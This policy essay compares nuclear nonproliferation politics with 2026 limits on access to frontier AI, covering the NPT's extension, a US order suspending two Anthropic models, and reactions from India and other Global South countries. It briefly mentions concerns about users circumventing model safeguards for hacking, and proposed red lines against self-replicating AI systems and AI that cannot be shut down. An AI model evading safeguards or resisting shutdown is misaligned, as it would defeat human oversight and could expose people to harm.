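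Knopf concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament will tend to increase support for nonproliferation, though probably modestly. His method is good for showing that neither side's argument covers every case. It can't establish that disarmament has an effect, let alone measure it, because a gap in the sceptics' argument shows only that a link is possible. He gives most weight to research showing that people react strongly to unfair treatment, but foreign ministries may not react the same way.

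Matthew Kroenig tested the idea statistically and found nothing. In Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, he compared the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 with three kinds of behaviour by other states:

- whether they explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons
- whether they gave sensitive nuclear help to states without the bomb
- how they voted on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council

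He found no evidence that arsenal size was related to any of them, and the result held when he measured American weapons in other ways. This is strong evidence against the simple claim that fewer American warheads mean fewer countries seeking the bomb.

The study is much weaker evidence about broken promises. The American arsenal was the same for every country in a given year, so the study has only 67 annual values, which rose and fell with the Cold War. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, which makes a small effect on acquisition hard to detect. The voting measure also leaves out most of the countries that complain, because countries like Egypt and Indonesia are usually not on the Security Council. And a warhead count doesn't show whether a president has dropped a commitment or the Senate has refused a treaty.

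Other scholars had studied the question little before then. Gartzke and Kroenig noted in their introduction to a journal issue on nuclear posture that few had examined whether states' policies speed up or slow down the spread of nuclear weapons.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Kroenig mostly tests direct links and Knopf relies mainly on indirect ones. A bipartisan American commission made a similar distinction in 2009. According to Reif (2013), the commission doubted that American cuts alone would have any good effect on North Korea or Iran, but warned that other nations might not support nonproliferation unless the nuclear powers took further agreed steps to rely less on their weapons.

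A survey experiment could test the fairness argument more directly by telling some people about broken disarmament promises, telling others nothing, and asking both groups whether their country should accept stricter inspections. There may be no published experiment of this kind. In the nearest one, *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog and Baron showed 1,219 Americans various criticisms of the 2017 ban treaty. Official criticism increased opposition to the treaty but barely changed people's existing dislike of nuclear weapons. These results help explain opinion in a nuclear-armed state, but not how people in states without nuclear weapons, such as Brazil and Indonesia, react to the unequal rules.

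*Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* reports on a larger survey, which polled 27,250 people in 24 countries in 2023. Around the world, people supported keeping nuclear arsenals for deterrence and also wanted to eliminate them. So a public that says it wants disarmament may not punish the nuclear powers for delaying it. Surveys also leave out the officials who make most nuclear policy, and a handful of officials mattered a great deal in 1995.

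### How the treaty became permanent

When the NPT's first 25 years ran out in 1995, a majority of members could extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The non-nuclear states were a majority, so this was their best chance to demand disarmament in return for an extension.

South Africa had unusual authority at the conference because it had given up its nuclear weapons and ended apartheid, and Nelson Mandela was its president. It had also just joined the Non-Aligned Movement, most of whose members opposed an indefinite extension of the NPT. The ANC shared their view of the treaty. In 1994 Abdul Minty, its leading voice on nuclear matters, called the NPT "a discriminatory treaty" that put very little pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm.

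South African diplomats had a plan to increase that pressure. Peter Goosen, who ran nonproliferation policy at the foreign ministry, and Jean du Preez, the desk officer for the NPT, wanted to extend the treaty through a series of fixed periods, with members voting to start each new one. If the nuclear powers did nothing about disarmament, the others could refuse to start another. Most countries were expected to want five-year periods and the United States at least 25, so the South Africans meant to offer 15 as a compromise. They kept the plan quiet. When foreign diplomats asked, they said they favoured "perpetual" extension, and the Americans and Canadians didn't realise that this was different from "indefinite".

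The Clinton administration lobbied South Africa hard. President Bill Clinton and the retired general Colin Powell wrote to Mandela in February 1995. Shortly afterwards Clinton told Mandela's deputy, Thabo Mbeki, "Permanent renewal of the NPT is my top foreign policy priority". On 1 April, 16 days before the conference opened, Mbeki met ministers and officials at a government guest house in Pretoria. They expected him to approve some form of limited extension. According to du Preez's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2026), Mbeki instead said the treaty was too important to risk. He argued that freedom from the threat of nuclear annihilation was close to a human right, so South Africa had to support indefinite extension without conditions.

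Mbeki proposed attaching a set of principles that would carry moral weight but could not end the treaty. Goosen and du Preez had one night to write them. Neither had attended an NPT conference before, and Goosen remembered them asking each other, "Well, what are we going to ask for?" Their list included bans on nuclear tests and on making material for bombs, as well as cuts in existing arsenals.

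Accounts differ on why Mbeki changed course. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that South Africa gave up the rolling extension partly under pressure from the United States and its allies. Du Preez, who was present, says there is no evidence that American pressure influenced Mbeki. Onderco and Van Wyk also think scholars have overstated its influence, since the United States lobbied about 70 other countries too. But they could not interview Mbeki or find South African records of his talks in Washington, and they note that he considered good relations with the United States essential. The United States certainly did apply pressure, but it is still unclear whether that decided the matter.

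Foreign Minister Alfred Nzo announced the position on 19 April. He said criticism of the treaty's inequities was valid but should not undermine the security it provided, and he called the principles a "lodestar" for judging future progress. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, made the South African draft the basis for private talks among about 25 delegations, who went through 11 versions.

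The members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote on 11 May, according to InDepthNews' *25 Years After the Indefinite Extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The same package contained the disarmament principles, a stronger review process, and a resolution endorsing a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Dhanapala told the conference that permanence did not mean "the permanence of nuclear apartheid between nuclear haves and have-nots".

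### What the promises bought

In 1995, the five nuclear powers promised disarmament and won a permanent nonproliferation treaty. Reif finds it hard to imagine the other states agreeing if the five had denied any duty to disarm. But the vote counts make it less certain that the promise won their support.

Indefinite extension needed about 90 votes. Two weeks before the conference, German diplomats counted 101 countries as firm supporters and 12 more as leaning that way. Canada later claimed 103 signatures on a list of sponsors. Onderco and Van Wyk believe indefinite extension would have passed anyway, which is consistent with these counts. Du Preez disagrees, writing that the Canadian list was secret and that many who signed it would probably have voted the other way in public. Two advocacy groups reviewed the delegations' statements and found only 63 to 73 delegations clearly in favour.

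Even if the German count was right, a narrow vote would have left dozens of members permanently bound by a decision they had opposed. The promises secured a consensus, which mattered a good deal because critics already doubted the treaty's legitimacy. They are therefore some evidence of an indirect link between disarmament and support for nonproliferation. They also show that promises of disarmament can win support before anyone has disarmed, which gives the nuclear powers a reason to keep making them.

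Critics complain that the non-nuclear states traded away their leverage, and Du Preez accepts that making the treaty permanent weakened that leverage. In June 1995 Minty defended South Africa's choice to support permanence, but he still described the treaty as giving the nuclear powers "a virtual monopoly" (Minty 1995, *The South African concept on nukes*).

This leverage had a serious flaw, because using it meant threatening a treaty that most non-nuclear states wanted for their own safety. Under a 25-year extension, the next decision would have fallen to the conference that met in 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, and du Preez suspects the members could not have agreed to renew. South Africa's 15-year periods would have led to votes in about 2010, a good time for the treaty, and 2025, a very bad one. The prospect of these votes might have made the nuclear powers disarm faster, but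 the votes might also have ended the treaty.

### From 2000 to 2026

The next review conference, in 2000, was the high point. South Africa had helped found the New Agenda Coalition in 1998, a group of middle powers that included Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico and Sweden. At the conference, the coalition negotiated privately with the five nuclear-weapon states through a Norwegian moderator. The five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, as part of the 13 practical steps. Du Preez credits the American delegation with engaging seriously, so a nuclear-weapon state's willingness to negotiate did make a difference, but only until the next US administration abandoned the steps.

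Members reached no comparable agreement in 2005 but did in 2010, after President Barack Obama had embraced the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. That fits the linkage argument, although one successful conference is weak evidence for it.

Every conference since then has failed. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document over a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, an idea that dated back to the 1995 package. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. In 2026 the final obstacle was the dispute between the United States and Iran. Three conferences in a row had never failed before, Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*.

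None of these three conferences broke down directly over the pace of disarmament. In 2026 many non-nuclear states seem to have been ready to accept a weak text, and the disarmament section shrank long before the conference ended. The Arms Control Association reports that the five nuclear-weapon states, which were accusing one another of building up arsenals and breaking testing promises, "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific commitments. By the fourth revision, the draft no longer mentioned the urgency of disarmament, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, or a successor to the last US–Russian arms treaty, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). A call for "constructive dialogue" remained, and the non-nuclear states saved a passage supporting the test ban that the American delegation had tried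 to remove.

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the document forward for adoption because he saw no consensus. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to both the Iran war and the five powers' refusal to talk seriously about disarmament. The New Agenda Coalition said it had expected more flexibility from the five powers, given how much others had shown. The next review conference is due in 2031.

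Most items on South Africa's 1995 list are still unfinished. The 1996 test ban still needs ratification by nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Negotiations on a ban on bomb material have made no progress. The nuclear powers could point to large results on only one item, reducing the number of warheads.

### Fewer warheads, same complaint

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by more than 80 percent, from a peak of about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to an estimated 12,187 in January 2026. The complaint of "nuclear apartheid" has persisted despite this fall, which suggests that it was not about the number of warheads.

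The table gives estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). Usable warheads are those in military stockpiles. Retired warheads are due to be dismantled.

| State | Usable, January 2025 | Usable, January 2026 | Retired, January 2026 | Total, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
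| China | 600 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 | – | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | – | 60 |
| World | 9,614 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

Russia and the United States still own almost 86 percent of all nuclear warheads. The total fell slightly in 2025, but only because those two countries were dismantling retired warheads (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). The number of usable warheads rose by about 130, partly because SIPRI revised its estimate for Russia. Kristensen and Korda expect new warheads to soon outnumber those being dismantled.

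Knopf explains most convincingly why the cuts earned so little credit. American officials cite reductions as proof that they are honouring the disarmament article, but non-nuclear states mostly look for signs of whether the five intend to keep nuclear weapons for good. He suggests that American ratification of the test ban would be an especially strong signal. The United States would not have to destroy any warheads, but it would accept a permanent limit on developing new ones.

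A country that cuts its arsenal from 30,000 warheads to 5,000 remains in much the same position relative to a country with none. It can still destroy that country, and the NPT still classes it as a nuclear-weapon state. Washington and Moscow also made most of their cuts in bargains with each other, to reduce costs and dangers they both faced. Non-nuclear states could welcome the cuts without seeing them as concessions made for their sake.

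The cuts were still real restraint. They left fewer weapons that could be launched by mistake or stolen, and no country can get to zero without making cuts first. But a cut on the way to zero looks the same as one that clears out surplus, so non-nuclear states have to judge from other evidence. The dropped promises of 2000 and the deleted wording of 2026 both suggest that the cuts were clearing out surplus.

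For much of the post-Cold War period, the United States and Russia could at least answer Trivedi's old demand for a halt to production by saying that their arsenals were shrinking, even as China, India, Pakistan and North Korea added to theirs. That answer is getting harder to give. China's arsenal is growing fastest, though even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Britain raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260 in 2021. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal and said France would stop publishing its size.

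### After New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the two countries have no agreed limits on their arsenals for the first time since 1972. The official declarations of deployed weapons that the treaty required have also ended, so outsiders now have to rely more on estimates. In March 2026 an American commander put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, about 200 more than SIPRI's estimate.

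In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep Russia within the treaty's central limits for another year and warned that losing them altogether would be a mistake. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) urged the Trump administration to accept and use the time to negotiate a replacement. At the NPT conference in spring 2026, Russia and China were still pressing the United States to consider the offer. By June, Kimball reported, no nuclear-armed states were negotiating limits or reductions with one another.

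The United States said it preferred talks that included China. China's delegate, Sun Xiaobo, refused and accused "the country with the largest nuclear arsenal" of shifting its responsibilities onto others. He meant the United States, although by SIPRI's count Russia's arsenal is slightly larger. He was arguing that the states with the most weapons should cut first. Non-nuclear states have been making roughly the same argument to all five nuclear-weapon states, including China.

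## How has the Global South reacted to limits on access to frontier AI?

Governments in the Global South have responded to US limits on access to frontier AI. The United States has restricted who may buy advanced chips and, for eighteen days in June 2026, who could use two of the strongest models. These governments have not yet had to respond to a ban on building frontier AI, because no treaty sets out who may build it. Their complaints therefore show how far the old nuclear grievance has carried over to AI only in the case of access limits.

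### The June order

In a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, the US Commerce Department on 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. The government feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards and misuse the models, especially for hacking. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

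The company complied but objected that the evidence was too weak to justify withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and open process set out in law.

The order also stretched export law. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and it had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The department used that rule to restrict all foreigners.

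The department restored access in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 "trusted partners", made up of American companies and federal agencies, use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June it withdrew the order, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, as it had been before the order. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

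In one way the order was closer to apartheid than the NPT is, because it sorted individuals by nationality, which most acquire at birth. The ban covered an Indian engineer in California but not an American engineer in Bengaluru. It also covered British and German engineers, so it separated Americans from everyone else, not the North from the South. In practice Americans lost the models too, and the inequality only became visible on 26 June, when American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back.

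### India asks for a guarantee

Indian politicians responded within a day. Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament who leads the youth wing of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party, complained that Washington had cut off "every foreign national on earth, overnight, without notice". In Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026), he says a country of India's "civilisational weight", with its own security problems, has no choice but to build "sovereign AI capability", which loosely means models and computing power that the country controls. Like Jaswant Singh in 1998, Surya appealed to both India's security and its rank, and concluded that India should build the technology itself.

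The government seems to have agreed. It asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find gaps in India's AI strategy and suggest how to close them, according to an Economic Times report cited in Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. India's main AI programme, launched in 2024, has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, a little over $1 billion, and more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. By comparison, investors had valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in May. India could not replace the American models soon, which helps explain why its officials were also asking Washington for reliable access.

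Prime Minister Narendra Modi raised access to frontier AI models on 17 June at the G7 summit of rich democracies, which India attended as a guest. According to the text published by the Embassy of India, Kathmandu, he argued that no country can be secure in cyberspace unless all countries are, so access to the models should be "broad and inclusive". But in his own summary, published on the prime minister's website (PMIndia, 2026), he asked for access for "all democratic countries".

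Modi's argument applies to every country, but his request leaves out China and many of the Global South governments that India often claims to speak for. In 1967 V.C. Trivedi had asked for one rule for all parties. Modi was asking the Americans to keep limiting access but to include India among the countries that have it.

The most specific request came from S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's electronics and information technology ministry, who was in Washington later that month. He told the news agency ANI that if India was going to use the technology, "we can't have abrupt cut-offs" (*US-India AI Talks* (2026)). While the order was still in force, he also told the South China Morning Post that American officials had said they would not cut off access once they had granted it, which he took as "an assurance" (Seth (2026), *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica'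 expands*).

The assurance was weak. Krishnan was recalling a conversation, and Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary for economic affairs, would say in public only that the talks were sensitive and that Washington would continue a "gradual measured approach" to releasing the models. The wording covers access India already has, so it would not oblige the United States to provide the next model. Krishnan told ANI that it also applied only to "trusted partners". A few days later, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the ban.

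Cromer (2026), in *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits*, argues that the American move away from predictable export rules is making India hedge against relying heavily on American technology. India has dealt with unreliable American supply before, with fuel for its reactors at Tarapur. Asking for guarantees of access while building domestic models is sensible, because either could fail.

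### Joining the suppliers

The United States responded to India's nuclear grievance in 2008 by admitting it to nuclear trade after decades of restrictions. With AI, the restrictions came after admission. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group meant to secure the AI supply chain, on 20 February 2026 (Fortune (2026)). The group's interests range from critical minerals and chip factories to AI systems. India had been a member for almost four months when the June order barred its citizens from two models. Membership gave Krishnan officials to complain to but did not keep the models available.

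By the end of June, Pax Silica had 24 member countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean acknowledges that critics call the group unfocused, non-binding and centred on the United States, but he still thinks it is the best-placed group of its kind.

On 15 November ten countries signed the group's San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed on a common way to identify the technologies and infrastructure that advanced AI depends on, and promised to protect them together. The technologies include software, materials, manufacturing and knowledge. The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026) describes the dangers they had in mind as theft, illicit transfer and acquisition by hostile actors.

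India has in effect joined the countries that restrict technology. It had no seat when the nuclear suppliers first met in London in 1975, but in San Francisco it was helping a group of suppliers decide what to keep from others. No African or Latin American country signed the declaration, and neither did Pakistan. In Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the news agency PTI linked the agreement to competition with China, although the agreement doesn't name China.

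What India received is less clear. Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out that the declaration contains no investment, manufacturing contract or automatic access to controlled technology. It mainly leads to working groups. The 2008 nuclear waiver was worth more because it changed a rule. If Washington restricts a model again, India will have a stronger case for an exemption but will not be entitled to one.

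India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, has since linked the two parts of this policy, saying on 3 December that AI would reshape the global order and that India needed both stronger capabilities of its own and trusted partners (Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026)).

### The chip tiers of 2025

The American rule that looked most like the NPT was an earlier one on chips. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies were in the first tier and could buy advanced AI chips freely. Most countries, including India, were in the second and could buy only a limited number. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the third and could buy almost none. Global Voices' *The AI divide* (2025) complained that the rule favoured the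 Global North and left Africa with limited access.

Like the NPT, this was a published rule that gave different classes of state different rights, and a country that already had the technology wrote it. It also came close to being a development limit, because training a frontier model takes a great many chips. A country that could buy only a few might use AI but could hardly compete in building it.

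The tiers did not divide North from South neatly, though, since Poland, Switzerland and Israel were also in the second. A country's tier depended on how much Washington trusted it, which could change. India could therefore hope to move up, whereas it can never qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires a country to have tested a bomb before 1967. But countries can check the treaty's date for themselves, while they have to take Washington's word for whom it trusts.

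In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, and has not enforced it. Some Indians remained suspicious. The magazine Swarajya wrote that the framework still cast "a long shadow", because it set a precedent for restricting countries outside America's closest circle of allies. As the magazine expected, further sudden restrictions came with the order of June 2026, though that order also applied to the closest allies.

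India's experience of such limits is much older than modern AI and began with nuclear weapons. By 1987 the Reagan administration had been arguing for years about whether to let India buy a supercomputer. The Pentagon objected because of India's nuclear weapons programme and its ties to the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered Cray machine. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* uses this case to introduce today's limits on AI chips, which it argues create moral problems and may harm American security.

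Some Indian analysts treat nuclear and computing restrictions as part of one history of "technology denial". *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, studies cases in nuclear technology, space, defence and computing. It finds that denial works only when several countries jointly keep tight control of the supply chain, and the target cannot easily adapt and has no other partner available. It concludes that a country like India can turn denial into a long-term advantage by building its own capabilities. Takshashila's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* questions whether chip controls alone would hold back AI, because developers short of chips had found ways to use them more efficiently.

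This complaint is more confident than the one about "nuclear apartheid" was, since a government that expects to get around a restriction has less need to persuade the world that it is unjust.

### Who gets the strongest models first

Companies also decide who has access. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers did. Almost all the launch partners Anthropic listed were American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. About 50 organisations took part at first. On 2 June, ten days before the government's order, Anthropic announced about 150 more in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

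The company didn't publish a list of the countries. Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, names 14 of them, and India is the only one in the Global South. The other 13 are Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and eight countries in western Europe.

Anthropic chose organisations whose failure would hurt the most people, regardless of geography. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The first partners had already found over 10,000 serious flaws. When they fix one, everyone who uses the software is safer, including people in Lagos and Dhaka. But the programme does not help secure software that a Nigerian bank or a Bangladeshi ministry wrote for itself.

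The arrangement resembles Article V of the NPT, the rule on peaceful nuclear explosives that India denounced as part of an "atomic apartheid". Like nuclear explosives, AI can serve peaceful or hostile purposes, since a model that finds flaws for people to repair can also find them for attackers.

Anthropic has partly separated beneficial uses of its models from harmful ones, which nobody managed to do with nuclear explosives. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current Mythos and Fable models share an underlying model. Fable is on general sale and has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while Mythos is for vetted organisations. Security teams and life scientists can apply for access. An organisation can therefore qualify through the work it does, whereas nothing India does can make it a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. Still, a private company in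 San Francisco sets the criteria, and governments in the Global South have no vote on them.

### Complaints from Pakistan, Nigeria and Malaysia

The most direct comparison with nuclear history came from Pakistan. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Ahmad 2026), an essay published in The Express Tribune in July 2026, likened American AI policy to President Eisenhower's offer in December 1953 (the essay says April) to share peaceful nuclear technology under outside control. It argues that the offer let the United States decide who could be trusted with nuclear knowledge and who would lose it for stepping out of line, and concludes that expertise "was never really shared. It was leased". Pakistan learned this from decades of American sanctions over its own nuclear programme.

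Ahmad sees the June order as proof that AI works the same way. A Pakistani university, an Indian hospital or a Nigerian finance company may build its work around an American model, but it holds only a licence that Washington can withdraw. Ahmad also scorns the American invitation to build "sovereign" AI on American chips and models, which makes a country's independence a gift from the supplier.

The comparison works well for dependence on other countries but less well for rank among them. Nehru feared that Eisenhower's plan would put India's mines under outside control. In June 2026, Pakistan and India lost a service for eighteen days, but nobody asked them to hand over anything or accept inspectors.

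A Nigerian newspaper, BusinessDay, came closer to the idea of a hierarchy of people. It imagined a software engineer in Lagos who finds that he cannot use a leading AI system because he has the wrong passport, even though he has the money and the technology works. This closely matches the text of the June order, but in practice an engineer in Ohio could not use Fable 5 that week either.

Other governments wanted more than access. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, argued that developing countries should help to create AI instead of just buying it. He warned that they might end up hosting data centres and supplying the water, energy and land for them, while companies elsewhere made the decisions and took most of the profit (Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026)). Guaranteed access to Fable 5 would not resolve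 this complaint, which is about who owns the industry, much like Iran's old complaint about nuclear fuel.

Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, an opinion essay in TIME, that the rest of the world has little say in how AI companies build and test their systems or how governments control them. Some campaigners want a different technology altogether. In July, in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, two coalitions of civil society groups asked a UN meeting for AI led by the Global South, based on human rights and respectful of the planet's limits. Groups like these may care much less than India's government does about getting the latest American model.

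The Global South has some bargaining power. ORF America's *Global AI* finds that the largest and fastest-growing groups of users are in India, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and nearby markets, while research, computing power and investment remain in a handful of countries. AI companies lose customers whenever a government makes them cut off a country, so they will often be on the same side as the people who want access. The nuclear powers had no such commercial reason to supply bombs to non-nuclear states.

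### China's offer

China has made the most organised attempt to use the grievance over access to AI. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time and announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. According to Ahmad, 29 countries signed on as founding members. Xi presented the organisation as a response "to the call of the Global South" and promised developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years. Delegates warned that a divided AI industry could isolate emerging markets and concentrate advanced computing in rich countries (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*).

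The conference was well timed, meeting less than three weeks after the June order ended. But China's promises were more modest than its rhetoric, since a place in a seminar does not give a country chips, a frontier model or a say in what Chinese companies build.

China denounced the NPT and later joined it as a nuclear-weapon state. With AI it is again on both sides, speaking for countries that lack the technology while its own companies are among the few that can build frontier models. An African government might reasonably accept the training China offers but doubt its claims of solidarity.

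Even so, China's offer makes the politics of AI different from those of the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote that treaty together, so a country that disliked their draft could not turn to one for help against the other. On AI, the United States and China are competing for partners. By the Takshashila study's reasoning, American limits become much less effective once a country has another supplier. The rivalry also makes it harder to describe access to AI as one closed system. If the two countries agreed on joint limits, the comparison with 1968 would be much closer.

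### Why "divide" and not "apartheid"?

Almost nobody seems to call limits on frontier AI "AI apartheid" or "technology apartheid". Web searches for the two phrases found no minister, diplomat or commentator using either one this way. Searches miss speeches and articles in many languages, so somebody has probably used them, but critics of the limits usually use other words.

| Term | Who has used it | What they object to | What they want |
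|---|---|---|---|
| "Divide" | Jaishankar, Khalid, delegates in Shanghai | Unequal use of AI and computing power | Wider access and more investment |
| "Sovereign" AI | Surya, India at the UN | Dependence on foreign suppliers | Models built and controlled at home |
| "Democratic diffusion" | The New Delhi summit declaration | Concentration of AI resources | Voluntary sharing |
| "Technology denial" | Takshashila's researchers | Restrictions by suppliers | Domestic capability and other partners |
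| "Kill switch" | Some European lawmakers | Washington's power to withdraw a model | European AI sovereignty |

"Divide" is the mildest of these terms. Jaishankar used it in September, when he told ministers from the Global South that AI must not create new divides (*AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*, Hindustan Times, 2026). In *Geopolitical realignment and the Global South AI divide*, a column in South Africa's Mail & Guardian, Khalid (2026) notes that the Global North uses advanced AI at more than double the rate of the Global South and traces the gap to computing power and energy. Such a gap can exist without anyone having intended it, whereas calling it apartheid would mean accusing particular governments of writing it into law.

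The declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026 was just as careful. According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, the declaration referred to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary and non-binding scheme to widen access to basic AI tools. The charter did not prevent the cut-off four months later.

The language may be mild because the limits have been short-lived. The chip tiers lasted four months and the June order eighteen days, so a charge of permanent exclusion would have been hard to sustain. People do still use the word "apartheid" for new grievances. In 2021 the head of the World Health Organization, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the unequal supply of COVID-19 vaccines "vaccine apartheid".

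India may also be holding back criticism because it is negotiating for access. That can't be the whole explanation, since Singh published "Against Nuclear Apartheid" during his talks with Washington. But by then India had already tested its bombs and nobody could take them away, whereas in 2026 it was asking to use models that an American official could switch off.

Officials also disagree about whether AI resembles nuclear weapons. On the day the June order ended, the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced AI models to them. In October Jaishankar said AI was hard to compare with any other technology, including nuclear technology, because it has so many uses and will affect so many people (Cobrapost's *Mother Of All Technologies* (2026)). Each description suits the speaker's policy, because keeping AI from most countries looks responsible if it is like a weapon but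 keeps those countries poor if it is more like electricity.

Trivedi relied on this distinction in 1967, when he said countries like India could tolerate inequality in weapons but not in peaceful technology. The complaints of 2026 are mostly about the second kind of inequality. India wants to use American frontier AI and wants a promise that nobody will cut off its access. It has not argued that the technology is dangerous and that America should give it up.

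Jaishankar came closest to a position on development itself at the General Assembly on 26 September. "We believe in the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem," he said, meaning that countries should decide which models to develop as well as how to use them (Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026)). He was not answering a proposal to stop anyone from building frontier AI, but the June order had just given governments a practical reason to want their own models in case they were cut off again. A norm against building them would remove that protection.

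## Would a stigma on building frontier AI be called technology apartheid?

Somebody would almost certainly call such a stigma "technology apartheid". The spread of that charge would depend on whether the rule stopped the leaders as well as the newcomers, and on what happened to the models the leaders had already built. No government has had to take a side yet, because the proposals come from campaigners and researchers.

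### What the proposals ask for

The best-known proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement has 71,390 signatures.

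One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). But a prohibition that stays in place until most scientists are satisfied could last for decades, and a government that wanted to build the technology would experience it as a ban.

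Unlike the NPT, a norm against building superintelligence would not protect anyone who already has it, because nobody has built it yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) compares its proposal with the protocol that banned blinding laser weapons, which also aimed to stop a technology before it spread. Still, the companies closest to superintelligence are American and Chinese, and most proposals would let them keep the models that gave them their lead.

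A second campaign began a month earlier, in September 2025, at the UN General Assembly. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. It gives examples, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, or releasing systems that can copy themselves without permission, but it doesn't endorse particular red lines. Less than a month before the deadline, governments have not reached this agreement.

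Most of these examples restrict conduct and leave a country free to build a large model. They resemble the rules against using chemical weapons more than the rules about who may own nuclear weapons. A few, such as a ban on building systems that nobody could shut down, would limit development, but they would apply equally to companies in California and Bengaluru.

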